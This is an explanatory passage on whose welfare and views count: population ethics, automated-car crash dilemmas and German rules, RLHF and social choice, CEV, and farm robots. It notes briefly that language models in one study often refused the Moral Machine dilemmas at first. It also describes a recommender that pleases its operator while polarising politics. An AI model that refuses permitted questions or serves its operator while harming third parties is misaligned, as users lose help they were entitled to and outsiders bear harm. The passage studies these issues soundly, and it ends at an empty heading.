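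Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, accepts that it is greedy and denies that this is a fault. He explains incomparability by the fact that more than one order of preference can be permissible. For example, one reasonable person might think that a new life improves the world if it is above 20, and another might set the level at 75. Subtracting these levels from the woman's welfare gives the following scores:

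- With the level at 20, A scores 80, B scores 100 and C scores 110.
- With the level at 75, A scores 80, B scores 45 and C scores 55.

Both prefer C to B, but they disagree about whether either is better than A. On this account, adding the woman has weight, but reasonable people disagree about how much, so they also disagree about whether it makes up for the man's loss. This seems a good answer to the charge that greedy neutrality is incoherent.

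Allowing a range of levels is less help with Broome's practical worry. Climate change will kill huge numbers of people, and the disruption will also change how many people are ever born. Suppose it kills 50 million people, who lose 40 units of wellbeing each, and leads to a billion extra people living at 50. The deaths make the outcome worse by 2 billion units. If a new life improves the outcome only when its wellbeing is above 20, the extra lives make the outcome better by 30 billion. If the level is 75, they make it worse by 25 billion. When both levels are permissible, climate change is neither better nor worse than its absence, despite the deaths. Broome finds this absurd. A narrower range would make such results rarer, but it would also leave fewer lives whose creation counted as neutral.

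Broome therefore settles for a single neutral level. In an earlier paper, *Cost-benefit analysis and population* (2000), he had suggested that this level might be very vague, so that adding a person whose welfare fell anywhere within a wide range would be neither definitely good nor definitely bad. Even that, he thought, had incredible implications for cost-benefit analysis. Economists who put a value on road safety count the lives it saves but leave out the descendants of the people saved. If there is only one neutral level, the descendants may matter more than the people saved, and nobody has a settled theory of how much. Discounting future welfare would shrink the problem, but it would also imply that the deaths in Caesar's wars were much worse than the far more numerous deaths in the Second World War.

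He allows that the couple might have no responsibility to have a child, even if she would live above the neutral level and make nobody else worse off, and having her would therefore make the world better. The intuition of neutrality would then be about what people must do rather than about which outcomes are good. A consequentialist who requires everyone to bring about the best available outcome can't accept this. She would need a permission to do less than the best, like the one Lazar defends, and that permission doesn't follow from the value of the outcomes.

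## An automated car: which facts about people may affect the choice

Suppose an automated car's brakes fail as it approaches a crossing. If it keeps going, it may kill an eight-year-old girl who is crossing the road. If it swerves into a concrete barrier, it may kill its passengers, a couple in their late seventies. There is no time to ask anyone, so the car's programmer has to decide in advance what it should do. All three people already exist and have full moral status, but the programmer still has to decide which facts about them may affect the choice.

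Suppose she wants the car to minimise expected harm. The girl has a 30 percent chance of dying if the car keeps going, and each passenger has a 20 percent chance of dying if it swerves. If they died, the girl would lose 75 years of life and each passenger would lose 10.

| What the car adds up | If it keeps going | If it swerves | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's expected deaths | 0.3 | 0.4 | Keep going |
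| Everyone's expected years of life lost | 22.5 | 4 | Swerve |
| Passengers' expected deaths only | 0 | 0.4 | Keep going |
| Everyone's expected deaths, with passengers at half weight | 0.3 | 0.2 | Swerve |

"Minimise expected harm" is consistent with every row, so the programmer has to choose between the rows. She also has to decide how many broken legs are as bad as a death, and whether harm to a dog on the crossing counts.

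Nobody knows how often such emergencies happen. Drivers who die in crashes can't report whether they had a choice, and survivors may not have noticed one. But automated cars also distribute smaller risks whenever they pass a cyclist, and the programmer has to settle the same questions when setting how much room to leave.

### What the players of an online game chose

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, reported what members of the public would want such a car to do. Their website presented the dilemmas as a game, and visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions. In each dilemma, the player saw two groups of one to five characters and chose which group the car should kill. The characters included babies, pregnant women, athletes, executives, homeless people, criminals and pets.

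Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six factors twice each: species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The program also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers could estimate how much each of the nine factors changed a character's chance of being spared by averaging over everything else.

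Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. Players also favoured pedestrians who were crossing legally, though less strongly. They only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers, or to let the car stay on course.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The "Western" cluster covers North America and much of Europe. Players in the "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young and people of high status. Players in the "Southern" cluster, which covers Latin America, France and some territories with French influence, had much stronger preferences for both groups. They also strongly favoured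 women and fit people, and had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Players in countries with greater economic inequality treated rich and poor characters less equally, and players in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

### What the game could not record

The players were people who found the website and chose to play. Forty million decisions make the averages very precise, but only for this group. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may not be representative, and suggest that it arguably resembles the likely first buyers of automated cars. That would help a manufacturer learn what buyers will accept. But the people in front of the car may be quite unlike its buyers, and they have at least as much at stake.

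Players of the game also had to choose which group to spare. Someone who thought a car should ignore age could express that only indirectly, perhaps by tossing a coin or always letting the car go straight on. Suppose half the players always spared the young and the other half tossed a coin. The young would survive in 75 percent of the dilemmas and the old in 25 percent, a gap of 50 percentage points, almost exactly what the researchers found. The same gap would appear if every player leaned moderately towards the young. A government deciding whether to allow cars to consider age would want to know which explanation was true, because in the first case half the public might object.

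Players also knew for certain who everyone was and who would die, information no real car could have. Even a perfect survey would measure only what people prefer. Awad and colleagues say that officials need not follow public opinion, but should be ready to explain why if they don't. Turning many people's judgments into one rule is a further problem, and *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes several methods for doing so.

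### The same dilemmas for language models

Researchers have since put these dilemmas to large language models. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), the models often refused to answer at first. The paper warns that developers' safety training already influences the answers of commercial models, so the results partly reflect what developers decided. *SimBench* (2025) uses the dilemmas to test whether a model can imitate people. Its prompt describes the model as a user of the Moral Machine website, so a good score shows only that the model can predict what those users chose.

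The largest of these tests, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), compared 75 models and settings. The models had between 270 million and a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and most answered 10,000 dilemmas. Takemoto estimated each model's preferences on the nine factors and measured their overall distance from the human averages. This distance shrank by about 21 percent with every tenfold increase in size, so a model a thousand times larger would typically be about half as far away. Size accounted for only about half of the variation in distance between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to the human averages, and the difference was larger among smaller models. Almost all of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

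Takemoto describes the trend as an improvement in moral judgment, but the test measures agreement with the players. A model that ignored age would score about 0 on that factor, while the players scored 0.49. Even if it matched them on the other eight factors, its distance from them would be 0.49. A model would therefore do worse on the test for following the rule that an official German commission had already recommended.

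### The German commission's rules

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a group of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives, with a former constitutional judge as chair. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving Report* (2017) sets out twenty rules. Manufacturers should above all design cars that avoid dilemmas, for instance by driving defensively. Where harm is unavoidable, the ninth rule has four parts:

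- Cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People involved in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

Another rule requires cars to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. Moral Machine players would mostly agree, but a consequentialist who gives equal consideration to animals' interests could not, because the rule would require a car to run over a dog to spare someone a bruise. The commission itself saw a problem with including property, since hitting a tanker might cause an oil spill, and damage to the power grid could black out a city and injure many people. The commission kept the rule because the rule was technically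 feasible and would work in most cases.

### Age, sex and fragility

An impartial consequentialist can accept that a car should ignore sex and social status. Being an executive doesn't in itself mean that someone loses more by dying than a homeless person does. Age is different because the eight-year-old girl has far more life ahead of her than the passengers. Even under equal consideration of interests, her 75 remaining years can count for more than a passenger's 10.

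The commission's rule also excludes facts that affect how likely someone is to die. Suppose a car must hit one of two people at the same speed. A 30-year-old would have a 20 percent chance of dying and, if killed, would lose 50 years of life. An 80-year-old would have a 50 percent chance of dying and would lose 8 years. A car that minimised expected deaths would hit the younger person (0.2 deaths rather than 0.5), while a car that minimised expected years lost would hit the older one (4 years rather than 10). Under the rule, the car may not use age or frailty, so it has to treat the two collisions as equally bad. Even someone who thinks every death counts the same, whatever the victim's age, might object to ignoring that one person is two and a half times as likely to die.

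She could still support the rule because of its effects. Sensors might mistake a short adult for a child. Old people might be afraid to go out if they knew that every passing car was programmed to put other people's lives before theirs. If such emergencies are rare, ignoring age would cause few extra deaths, whereas the fear could affect millions of people every day. But Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash on the day an automated car sacrifices children. The argument from effects therefore depends on how people would react, and could support a narrower rule that let cars give priority to children but ignored every other difference.

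The commission appealed instead to the special dignity of each individual, which does not diminish with age. On this view, an 80-year-old has the same right to life as a girl of eight, and nobody may rank them. Fairness alone wouldn't justify excluding age, since one could argue that the girl has the stronger claim because she has had so little life. The exclusion rests on a right not to be ranked. A consequentialist who excluded age when judging outcomes, rather than only as a working rule, would have to ignore a real difference in what people lose.

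### Fewer injuries, but no trading of lives

A consequentialist will welcome programming that reduces the number of injuries, but may wonder how the commission can allow it while forbidding anyone to offset victims against one another. The commission answers that the programmer acts before anyone knows who the victims will be. If the software lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later kills. The commission compares this to vaccination, which may harm a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. Supporters of the ex ante approach appealed to prospects in the same way when they discounted small risks of death.

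The condition that everyone's risk must fall equally is harder to meet than it looks, because some people walk alone more often than others. Suppose that 20 times a year, a car has to hit either a person walking alone or a couple. If cars never swerve, and the lone walker and the couple are equally likely to be in the way, 10 lone walkers and 10 couples will die, or 30 people. If cars always hit the lone walker, 20 people will die. If everyone walks alone as often as with someone else, this policy cuts each person's risk by a third. But it doubles the risk for a widower who always walks alone.

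A consequentialist would accept this, because ten fewer people die. The commission's argument does not cover it, since the widower could truthfully say that the software was never in his interest. The commission's members also thought it reasonable to demand the fewest deaths when several people are already in danger and the car can only choose how many to save, but they could not reach full agreement and recommended further study.

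### People who did not create the risk

Suppose three friends are riding in an automated car when a lorry overturns in front of them. If the car stays on the road, it will hit the lorry, and each friend will have a 40 percent chance of dying. If it mounts the pavement, it will hit a man reading on a bench, who will have a 90 percent chance of dying.

| | Stay on the road | Mount the pavement |
|---|---|---|
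| Expected deaths | 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Who bears the risk | The three friends | A man with no part in the journey |

A car that minimised expected deaths would mount the pavement. The commission's rule forbids this because the friends are taking part in traffic and the man is not. With good seat belts and airbags, each friend's chance of dying might be only 10 percent. Staying on the road would then mean 0.3 expected deaths, and both approaches would keep the car there. They conflict only if the crash is very dangerous for the passengers or there are many passengers.

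Age affects welfare, so a car that ignores it leaves out a fact that matters to welfarists. The rule about involvement adds a fact that welfarism leaves out, since having nothing to do with the traffic doesn't make the man's death any worse for him. A consequentialist who isn't a welfarist could say that the death of an uninvolved person makes an outcome worse. If such a death counted double, the man's risk would count as 1.8 against the friends' 1.2, and the car would stay on the road. But with five friends in the car, their total would be 2.0 and the car would hit him. The commission's rule would protect him however many friends were in the car, so it works as a right rather than a weight.

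A more natural defence is that the friends chose to travel and enjoy the benefits, so it seems unfair for someone else to die because of their journey. But it is hard to say who counts as involved. A toddler in the back seat did not choose the journey. The man on the bench may have arrived by car ten minutes earlier. A pedestrian who crosses against a red light has helped to create the danger, but few people would say he had lost all protection.

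The commission also says that nobody may oblige a driver or passenger to sacrifice his own life for others. This is hard to reconcile with software that keeps the three friends on course for the lorry. Perhaps the difference is that staying on the road leaves the danger with the friends, while mounting the pavement transfers it to somebody else. A utilitarian would care about that difference only if it changed what happened to people.

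She might still favour the involvement rule for its effects. People could trust that pavements were safe, and passengers would have a reason to care about how well their cars protected them. The effect on sales could count against it. Suppose a country has 3,000 road deaths a year and would have half as many if every car were automated. If people refused to buy a car that might sacrifice them, and a tenth of driving was still done by humans as a result, there would be 1,650 deaths instead of 1,500. A utilitarian would not accept 150 extra deaths to save a few bystanders. Someone who thinks the man on the bench has a right not to be sacrificed would reply that other people's reluctance to buy these cars does not remove that right.

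### What German law requires

The German government adopted a plan to implement the commission's rules in August 2017, as Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* reported. Some of the rules later entered the government's bill on driverless vehicles, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). The bill requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid harming one protected interest or another, the system must consider how important each is, with human life first. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not give further weight to personal characteristics.

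The number of people in danger isn't a personal feature, so this wording seems to allow software that saves as many people as possible. The wording does not include the rule about involvement. A different provision mentions uninvolved people. Under that provision, the car must refuse a manoeuvre ordered by a human supervisor outside the car if it would endanger road users or uninvolved people, so both groups have the same protection in that case.

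A Bundestag committee recommended passing the bill with amendments, so the final text may differ from it in places. The act, dated 12 July 2021, allows driverless cars on public roads, but only in areas the authorities have approved.

### How fast the car should go

Most journeys involve no emergency, but the programmer still has to decide whose interests count. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) gives the example of a car's default speed. Driving faster saves the passengers time, while driving slower uses less energy and causes less pollution, which is better for almost everyone else. Baum cites a study in which the energy efficiency of automated cars varied by 13 percent depending on their programming.

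We can estimate the stakes using the carbon prices given at the start. Suppose a car emits 4 kilograms of carbon dioxide on a short journey and a faster setting adds 13 percent, or about half a kilogram. At $51 a tonne, the extra emissions cause just under 3 cents of damage worldwide. Suppose also that the passengers value their time at $10 an hour, and leave aside what they pay for energy.

- If the faster setting saves them three minutes, they gain 50 cents, and it is the better choice even if everybody counts.
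- If it saves them five seconds, they gain about 1.4 cents. The faster setting is then better if only the passengers count, but worse if everybody does.

As Baum stresses, a small difference in efficiency becomes enormous across all the world's cars, but the time saved grows in the same proportion, so the size of the fleet makes the decision more important without changing which setting is better. The price put on the damage can change that. At $380 a tonne, the EPA's highest estimate for emissions in 2030, the extra half-kilogram would cost about 20 cents, and the faster setting would have to save more than a minute to be worth it. Local air pollution and the danger to pedestrians would raise that threshold further.

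Letting passengers choose the speed gives standing only to them. Baum points out that the same happens when the software learns its default from the settings passengers usually choose. The pedestrian breathing the exhaust and the farmer in Bangladesh don't choose the speed, so software that learned only from passengers would have no information about how the speed harms them.

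## An AI system that learns from people's judgments: whose views and whose welfare

Most chatbots, like a car that learns its speed from its passengers, learn partly from people's judgments, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Then they train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In a variant called constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a language model judges which answers fit them.

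Anyone building such a system needs one list of those whose judgments train or govern it and another of those whose welfare it should weigh. A passenger who sets a car's speed may be on both. Developers have recruited people through online job platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork to compare answers. Someone who rates tax advice for users in another country is on the list of judges, but the advice may never affect her. A hen can be on the welfare list without being a judge.

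### A hen without a vote

Robots already manage livestock in some places, and Seth Baum expects that they may one day do most of the work on factory farms, because it is dangerous, unpleasant and repetitive. He argues that if robots learned their values only from humans, they could continue the present mistreatment of animals. The mistreatment might even get worse if software that reflects management's callousness replaced farmhands who feel some sympathy for the animals. Robots that also learned from the animals might find ways to treat them better without producing less food. If that proved impossible, they might produce less or, in the extreme case, conclude that the animals should go free.

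This argument is about what could happen, and it combines the list of those whose views count with the list of those whose welfare counts. Baum defines standing in AI design as having one's ethical views included when the system works out what to do. A hen can prefer one perch to another, but she presumably has no view about how society should treat hens. A robot that watched which perches she chose would gather evidence about her welfare, and it could give that welfare great weight without treating her as a source of ethical views.

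Suppose a robot can run the fans in a barn on a low or a high setting. The high setting uses more electricity, which reduces the owners' welfare by 2 units a day, but it spares the hens 10 units of discomfort. A robot that copies the manager, who always chooses the low setting, will choose it too. A robot that adds up the welfare of everyone who can feel anything will choose the high setting, even though it has no judgments from the hens. The owners could also ask a vet to judge what is best for the hens and train the robot on her answers. The robot would then learn from the vet's views alone and count only the hens' welfare.

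Leaving someone off the list of judges does not always harm them. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and thinks excluding them may not matter greatly if their parents have a say, since parents care about their children. He worries more about future generations, because people usually care less about the distant future. He also suggests letting people act as proxies for beings that cannot express a view. But someone has to choose the proxies, and a farm's owners might not choose the vet who cares most about hens.

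### What designers have to settle first

Baum mainly argues that designers must settle three matters before an AI system can learn society's values: whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). These correspond to listing, measuring and combining in a ranking by welfare, but here they apply to people's views.

Social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's views into a collective decision, shows how much that decision depends on the method of combining the views. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options.

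| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known voting rules pick three different winners:

- Under the Borda count, an option gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and passes its supporters to their next choice. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
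- Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the rule drops the narrowest of these results, A's win over B. That leaves B on top.

Changing who has a say can also decide the result. If the two people in the last row have no standing, B wins the Borda count with 22 points, against 21 for C and 20 for A. Developers may make such choices without noticing. They may never have heard of the Borda count, for example, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that RLHF with many people's comparisons amounts to one.

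The way people's views are measured can also change the result. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. The annual discount rates ranged from −6 percent, at which future gains matter more than present ones, to infinity, at which future gains do not matter at all. Some of the variation came from what people were valuing, such as money or health, but much of it seems to have come from how researchers measured their preferences. Baum also imagines an environmentalist who drives fast but says that people should drive slowly. A car that copied her driving would drive fast, while one that followed her answers to a questionnaire would drive slowly and save energy.

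As with the town council's choice of list, the AI system can't settle these matters itself, because any method it used would already give some people a say and not others. Baum compares this to extending the vote to women, who first gained it in the United States and other countries when men voted to give it to them.

The same example shows that the original list of judges doesn't determine the final one, because a group with a say can choose to give others one. But women depended on men's willingness to do so. A hen would be in a weaker position, since she could not campaign for a place on either list.

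### What the defenders of social choice say

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to use social choice theory openly instead of combining people's judgments by accident. They argue that this would make AI systems fairer and more widely accepted, and would generally give more accurate feedback on questions of truth.

The claim about accuracy is easiest to defend when there is a fact to discover. If 11 people each have a 60 percent chance of judging correctly whether a sentence is true, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about 75 percent of the time. Baum objects that to say a crowd gives better answers about ethics, we need a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd itself. This objection applies to the question of whether hens count, though not to ordinary facts. Most of the people judging that question also benefit from cheap eggs, so their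 mistakes may not be independent.

Conitzer and colleagues recognise that someone must decide whose preferences to include, and think social choice theory should help with that decision. For systems that affect too many people to consult, they suggest choosing a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. These are good ways to choose people from a larger group, but they can't determine who belongs to that group. Conitzer and colleagues begin by assuming a "stakeholder population" of everyone the system will affect. They add in a footnote that small children and animals may need others to represent them, so they do not assume that only adults count.

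They therefore disagree with Baum less than it first appears. Both think that designers face difficult choices about whose views to include and how to combine them. Baum concludes that society's combined view has less authority than its supporters think, and that designers might do as well to build in an ethical theory they choose themselves. He admits that they would still have to decide who counts. A car that maximised everyone's welfare and one that followed society's values might drive the same way, as long as both included future generations or both left them out.

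Designers who build their own theory into a system have to impose more of it on everyone else than designers whose system learns from people's judgments. Most people would accept a fair vote on a disputed question more readily than an engineer's opinion, even if an engineer had to set up the vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, describes its aim as establishing fair principles for including people's diverse values. That is a reasonable aim when choosing whose judgments the system learns from, but it doesn't determine whose welfare the system should weigh.

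### What humanity would want on reflection

In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV). CEV is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer. Yudkowsky thought that an AI's programmers deserved no bigger vote than anyone else. CEV resembles Harsanyi's informed preferences, but Yudkowsky applied the idea to the whole future of humanity.

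Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might protect hens better than a poll of shoppers would. People who understood what happens in a factory farm, and had time to think about it, might want an AI to protect the animals. The AI would then count hens' welfare because the human judges wanted it to. But if people still didn't care about hens after that reflection, CEV would give the hens no further protection. Extrapolating the hens' own volition would not obviously help, because a hen that knew more and thought faster than any human would be so unlike a hen that it is hard to say whose wishes the AI would be following.

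Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful thought that bringing people into existence can harm but never benefit them, and that humanity should therefore die out. Baum thinks most people's unreflective view is better. But he is judging the result by a standard that Benatar rejects, so the example will not persuade someone who thinks Benatar might be right. It does show that designers who choose coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) are taking a risk, because they don't know what views reflection will produce.

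A defender of CEV could reply that Benatar's view is unusual and would have little effect once the AI had combined everybody's wishes. But Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. If each member of the minority cared seven times as much, they would win by 70 to 60. Such a rule could help the few people who care intensely about hens, but also a small group who wanted humanity to end.

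Designers would also have to decide whether to extrapolate what people would think alone or after discussion, and how long to let the process run. Yudkowsky favoured shared reflection because he thought contact with others makes people nicer. Baum points out that groups also fall into groupthink and favour their own members.

The choice of whose volition to extrapolate would matter less if everyone reached the same conclusions on reflection. An AI that started from its programmers alone would then get the same result as one that started from all of humanity. Nobody knows whether people would agree in this way, and Baum gives a case in which they might not. Suppose people today would prefer, even on reflection, that nobody enhanced humans into "posthumans" with far greater abilities. Posthumans may then never exist if only present humans have standing, but if possible posthumans have standing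 too, their wish to exist could outweigh the human preference. The designers would first have to decide whether possible beings count, as the couple did when they wondered whether to have a child.

### One function to select, another to value

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) presents a formal model of a machine that has to choose between several options. The model separates deciding what is relevant from deciding how much it matters. One function, f_M, takes an option and its context and selects the morally relevant factors. Another, v_M, gives the option a value based on those factors. The machine then works out which options are permissible and picks one.

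In their example, a program moderates social media. Someone has posted an article about the dangers of chemical weapons with the photograph "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child during the Vietnam War. The program can remove the post or leave it up. It has information on six factors, including the hour of posting and the author's name, and f_M selects three of them.

| Relevant factor | Remove the post | Leave it up |
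|---|---|---|
| The photo shows a naked child | + | − |
| The photo is in the public domain | neutral | + |
| The photo is historically important | − | + |

In the simplest version, v_M counts the plus signs, and leaving the post up wins by 2 to 1. If f_M instead selects only the child's nakedness, removing the post wins by 1 to 0. The photograph, the context and the method of valuing are the same, but the program now censors the post because someone has narrowed the list of relevant factors.

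The model also lets f_M select different factors for different options. In Baum and Slavkovik's version, it selects only the nakedness for removal, but all three factors for leaving the post up. This difference doesn't affect the result if v_M only counts plus signs. But if v_M also subtracted the minus signs, the options would tie, with removal scoring 1 and leaving the post up scoring 2 − 1 = 1. If f_M also selected the photo's historical importance for removal, removal would fall to 0 and the post would stay up.

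One factor that f_M leaves out is that the photograph shows a living person, Phan Thi Kim Phúc. If f_M selected this factor and it counted in favour of removal, each side would have 2 plus signs. If she wanted people to see the photograph, the factor could count in favour of leaving it up, which would then win by 3 to 1. The program can't weigh this factor correctly unless someone finds out what she wants. Putting her on the welfare list would therefore give the designers a reason to ask for her judgment as well.

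The machine might not need f_M, since v_M could mark every irrelevant factor as neutral. Baum and Slavkovik require any rule for combining values to give the same result whether or not a neutral value is included. Under such a rule, marking a factor as neutral has the same effect as leaving it out. Addition meets this requirement, but averaging does not, as the example of the hundred islanders at level zero showed. Designers who use addition can build relevance into either function, but they still have to decide which factors make no difference.

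Baum and Slavkovik agree with Seth Baum that asking the public doesn't remove the need for moral choices. They also think some decisions belong to one person. Someone who believes nudity is always wrong may want her phone to block nude images. If the phone followed the average opinion of all users, it would override her choice about her own device. The social media platform's decision is harder because it also affects people who want to see the photograph.

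### The operator's goals and everyone else's

Even a system that does exactly what its operator wants may harm others. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, meaning whoever creates, runs and controls it. They call it socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's broader goals and take into account the welfare of everybody it affects.

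One of their examples is a program that recommends posts on a social network. Its operator, Mark, wants people to spend more time on the site. The program achieves this but also makes politics much more polarised, and when Mark finds out, he does nothing. The program is directly aligned but not socially aligned. Suppose it benefits Mark by 5 units of welfare and his users by 3, but harms other people by 12. Mark is pleased, and his users may be too, but total welfare falls by 4.

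Korinek and Balwit would allow AI systems to cause some harm to others. A company that builds a better product, for example, takes customers from its rivals, and most societies allow this. They suggest that a system should follow the rankings that people generally agree on, such as that saving lives is good, and that laws and institutions should help to resolve disagreements about the rest.

Their definition of social alignment covers both whose views count and whose welfare counts, and the two may conflict. "Society's goals" are the goals of its members, while "everybody it affects" could include hens. If most people wanted cheap eggs however much the birds suffered, a farm robot could serve society's goals while ignoring the welfare of most of those it affected. General agreement would probably stop the robot from beating hens for no reason, but might not settle whether it should keep them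 in cages.

An altruistic operator could narrow the gap by caring about everyone the system affects. Korinek and Balwit warn that she might misjudge what society wants, or fail to notice when it changes, and would then act as a dictator. This objection is serious when she is deciding for adults who can speak for themselves, but weaker when the only alternative is that nobody considers the hens.

### Three questions about the same eggs

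Tan and colleagues point out that researchers use "preferences" to mean several things. Elicited preferences are whatever people reveal through a developer's method, such as choosing between two answers. Welfare preferences concern only what is good for the person herself. All-things-considered preferences concern what is best overall, including moral reasons.

In an example from Tan and colleagues, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that could write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The answers are a fair guide to the users' immediate welfare. But this is the wrong question for deciding whether the model should write such stories, because the answers leave out the authors' rights and the law. Tan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. Giving the authors votes might not protect them, since readers far outnumber them.

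The fans in the barn raise the same problem. Suppose running them on the high setting makes eggs slightly more expensive, and a developer asks five shoppers three questions.

| Question | Cheaper eggs | Better air for the hens |
|---|---|---|
| Which box of eggs would you pick up in the shop? | 4 | 1 |
| Which is better for you? | 5 | 0 |
| Which is better, considering everyone affected? | 2 | 3 |

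All the answers come from the same five people, but only the last question makes them consider the hens. A developer who already thinks hens matter has a reason to ask that question, while one who thinks only shoppers matter would see the others as more accurate. The choice of question therefore affects the welfare list.

The last question gives hens only as much protection as the shoppers think they deserve. If one of the three who chose better air changed her mind, the robot would switch to the low setting, even though the hens would suffer just as much under that setting as they would have before she changed her mind. Ng's warning about double counting also applies if the robot adds these answers to a separate measure of the hens' welfare.

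Tan and colleagues think developers should give each system standards that suit its role and that everyone with a stake in it could accept, rather than treat people's combined preferences as the goal. A good assistant, for example, would respect the values of people other than its user and might refuse to help harm them. Standards like these can protect a minority from a hostile majority. But hens and future people can't take part in the negotiations or walk out of them, so they need someone there who cares about them for their own sake.

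### What developers tell their models about others

Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes those whose instructions the model should follow from those whose welfare it should consider. The first group, called "principals", consists of Anthropic, the businesses that use Claude in their products, and users. Claude should still care about the wellbeing of other people. If it negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. The constitution's long list of things to weigh also includes the welfare of non-human beings whose interests matter morally, but the constitution does not say how much weight to give them.

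The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (May 2024), the company's published rules for its models, asked them to consider benefits and harms to a broad range of stakeholders, including the general public. This instruction makes the welfare of third parties count, but leaves open whether "stakeholders" includes animals or people not yet born.

Rules do not show how models behave. In *What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (2025), Kanepajs, Basu and colleagues tested models' behaviour with 1,850 questions based on the titles of Reddit posts and 2,500 artificial ones, which combined 50 kinds of animal with 50 scenarios. Language models judged whether each answer was likely to increase or reduce harm to animals, and the researchers corrected for the judges' tendency to favour their own answers. The results differed significantly between models and between kinds of animal. But the judges,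 like the models they judged, had presumably learned attitudes to animals from human writing.

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models with 1,003 items and with questions that psychologists ask people. The models reliably recognised statements that discriminated against animals because of their species, but rarely condemned those statements. When they had to choose between saving one human and saving several animals, they chose the human more often than people did. However, they tended to favour an animal when its mental capacities were described as greater than the human's, so they may not simply prefer humans. They often helped to justify harm to farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals.

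The contrast between farmed animals and other animals fits Seth Baum's concern about machines that learn only from humans, because many people treat pigs and dogs very differently. But it doesn't prove that human feedback caused the difference, and newer models may behave differently. These tests also don't show what a model would do if it were running a farm.

### Changing who is there to count

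An AI system that follows society's values gives people a reason to change who belongs to society. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes ways to do this during a system's design and use.

Designers could give standing only to their allies. Several rules are defensible, such as including everyone alive today or also including future generations, but a designer could selfishly pick the one that gives her the result she wants and then defend it on principle. Baum compares this to governments that hold sham elections to look legitimate. An AI company could similarly choose which people to ask and then claim that its product follows the people's values.

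Once a system is in use, somebody could change its conclusions by killing people who disagree. Baum imagines that one country builds a powerful AI to follow the values of every living human. A rival country then kills the first country's entire population, and the AI adopts the attackers' values. Less violent methods include frightening people out of taking part or telling them the wrong date for it. If AI systems had standing, owners could make millions of copies of the systems that agreed with them.

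Past violence can bias a system even if nobody intends it to. Baum observes that Indigenous peoples would be a much larger share of the world's population if not for genocide, and that they tend to value animals, nature and future generations more than other groups do. A system that counted the views of everyone alive today would therefore draw on fewer people who value these highly, and would protect them less than if the genocides had not happened.

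Baum argues that designers need a separate moral standard to tell good influence from bad. Teaching ethics and campaigning for women's suffrage also change a society's values, but few people would want to prevent either. If designers count every living adult, they cannot use that rule to explain what is wrong with killing opponents, because the dead no longer count. Designers could keep a fixed list of everyone alive on a certain date and keep counting the recorded views of those who die. This would remove one reason to kill opponents, but people born later would have no say.

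### Giving the public a say at each stage

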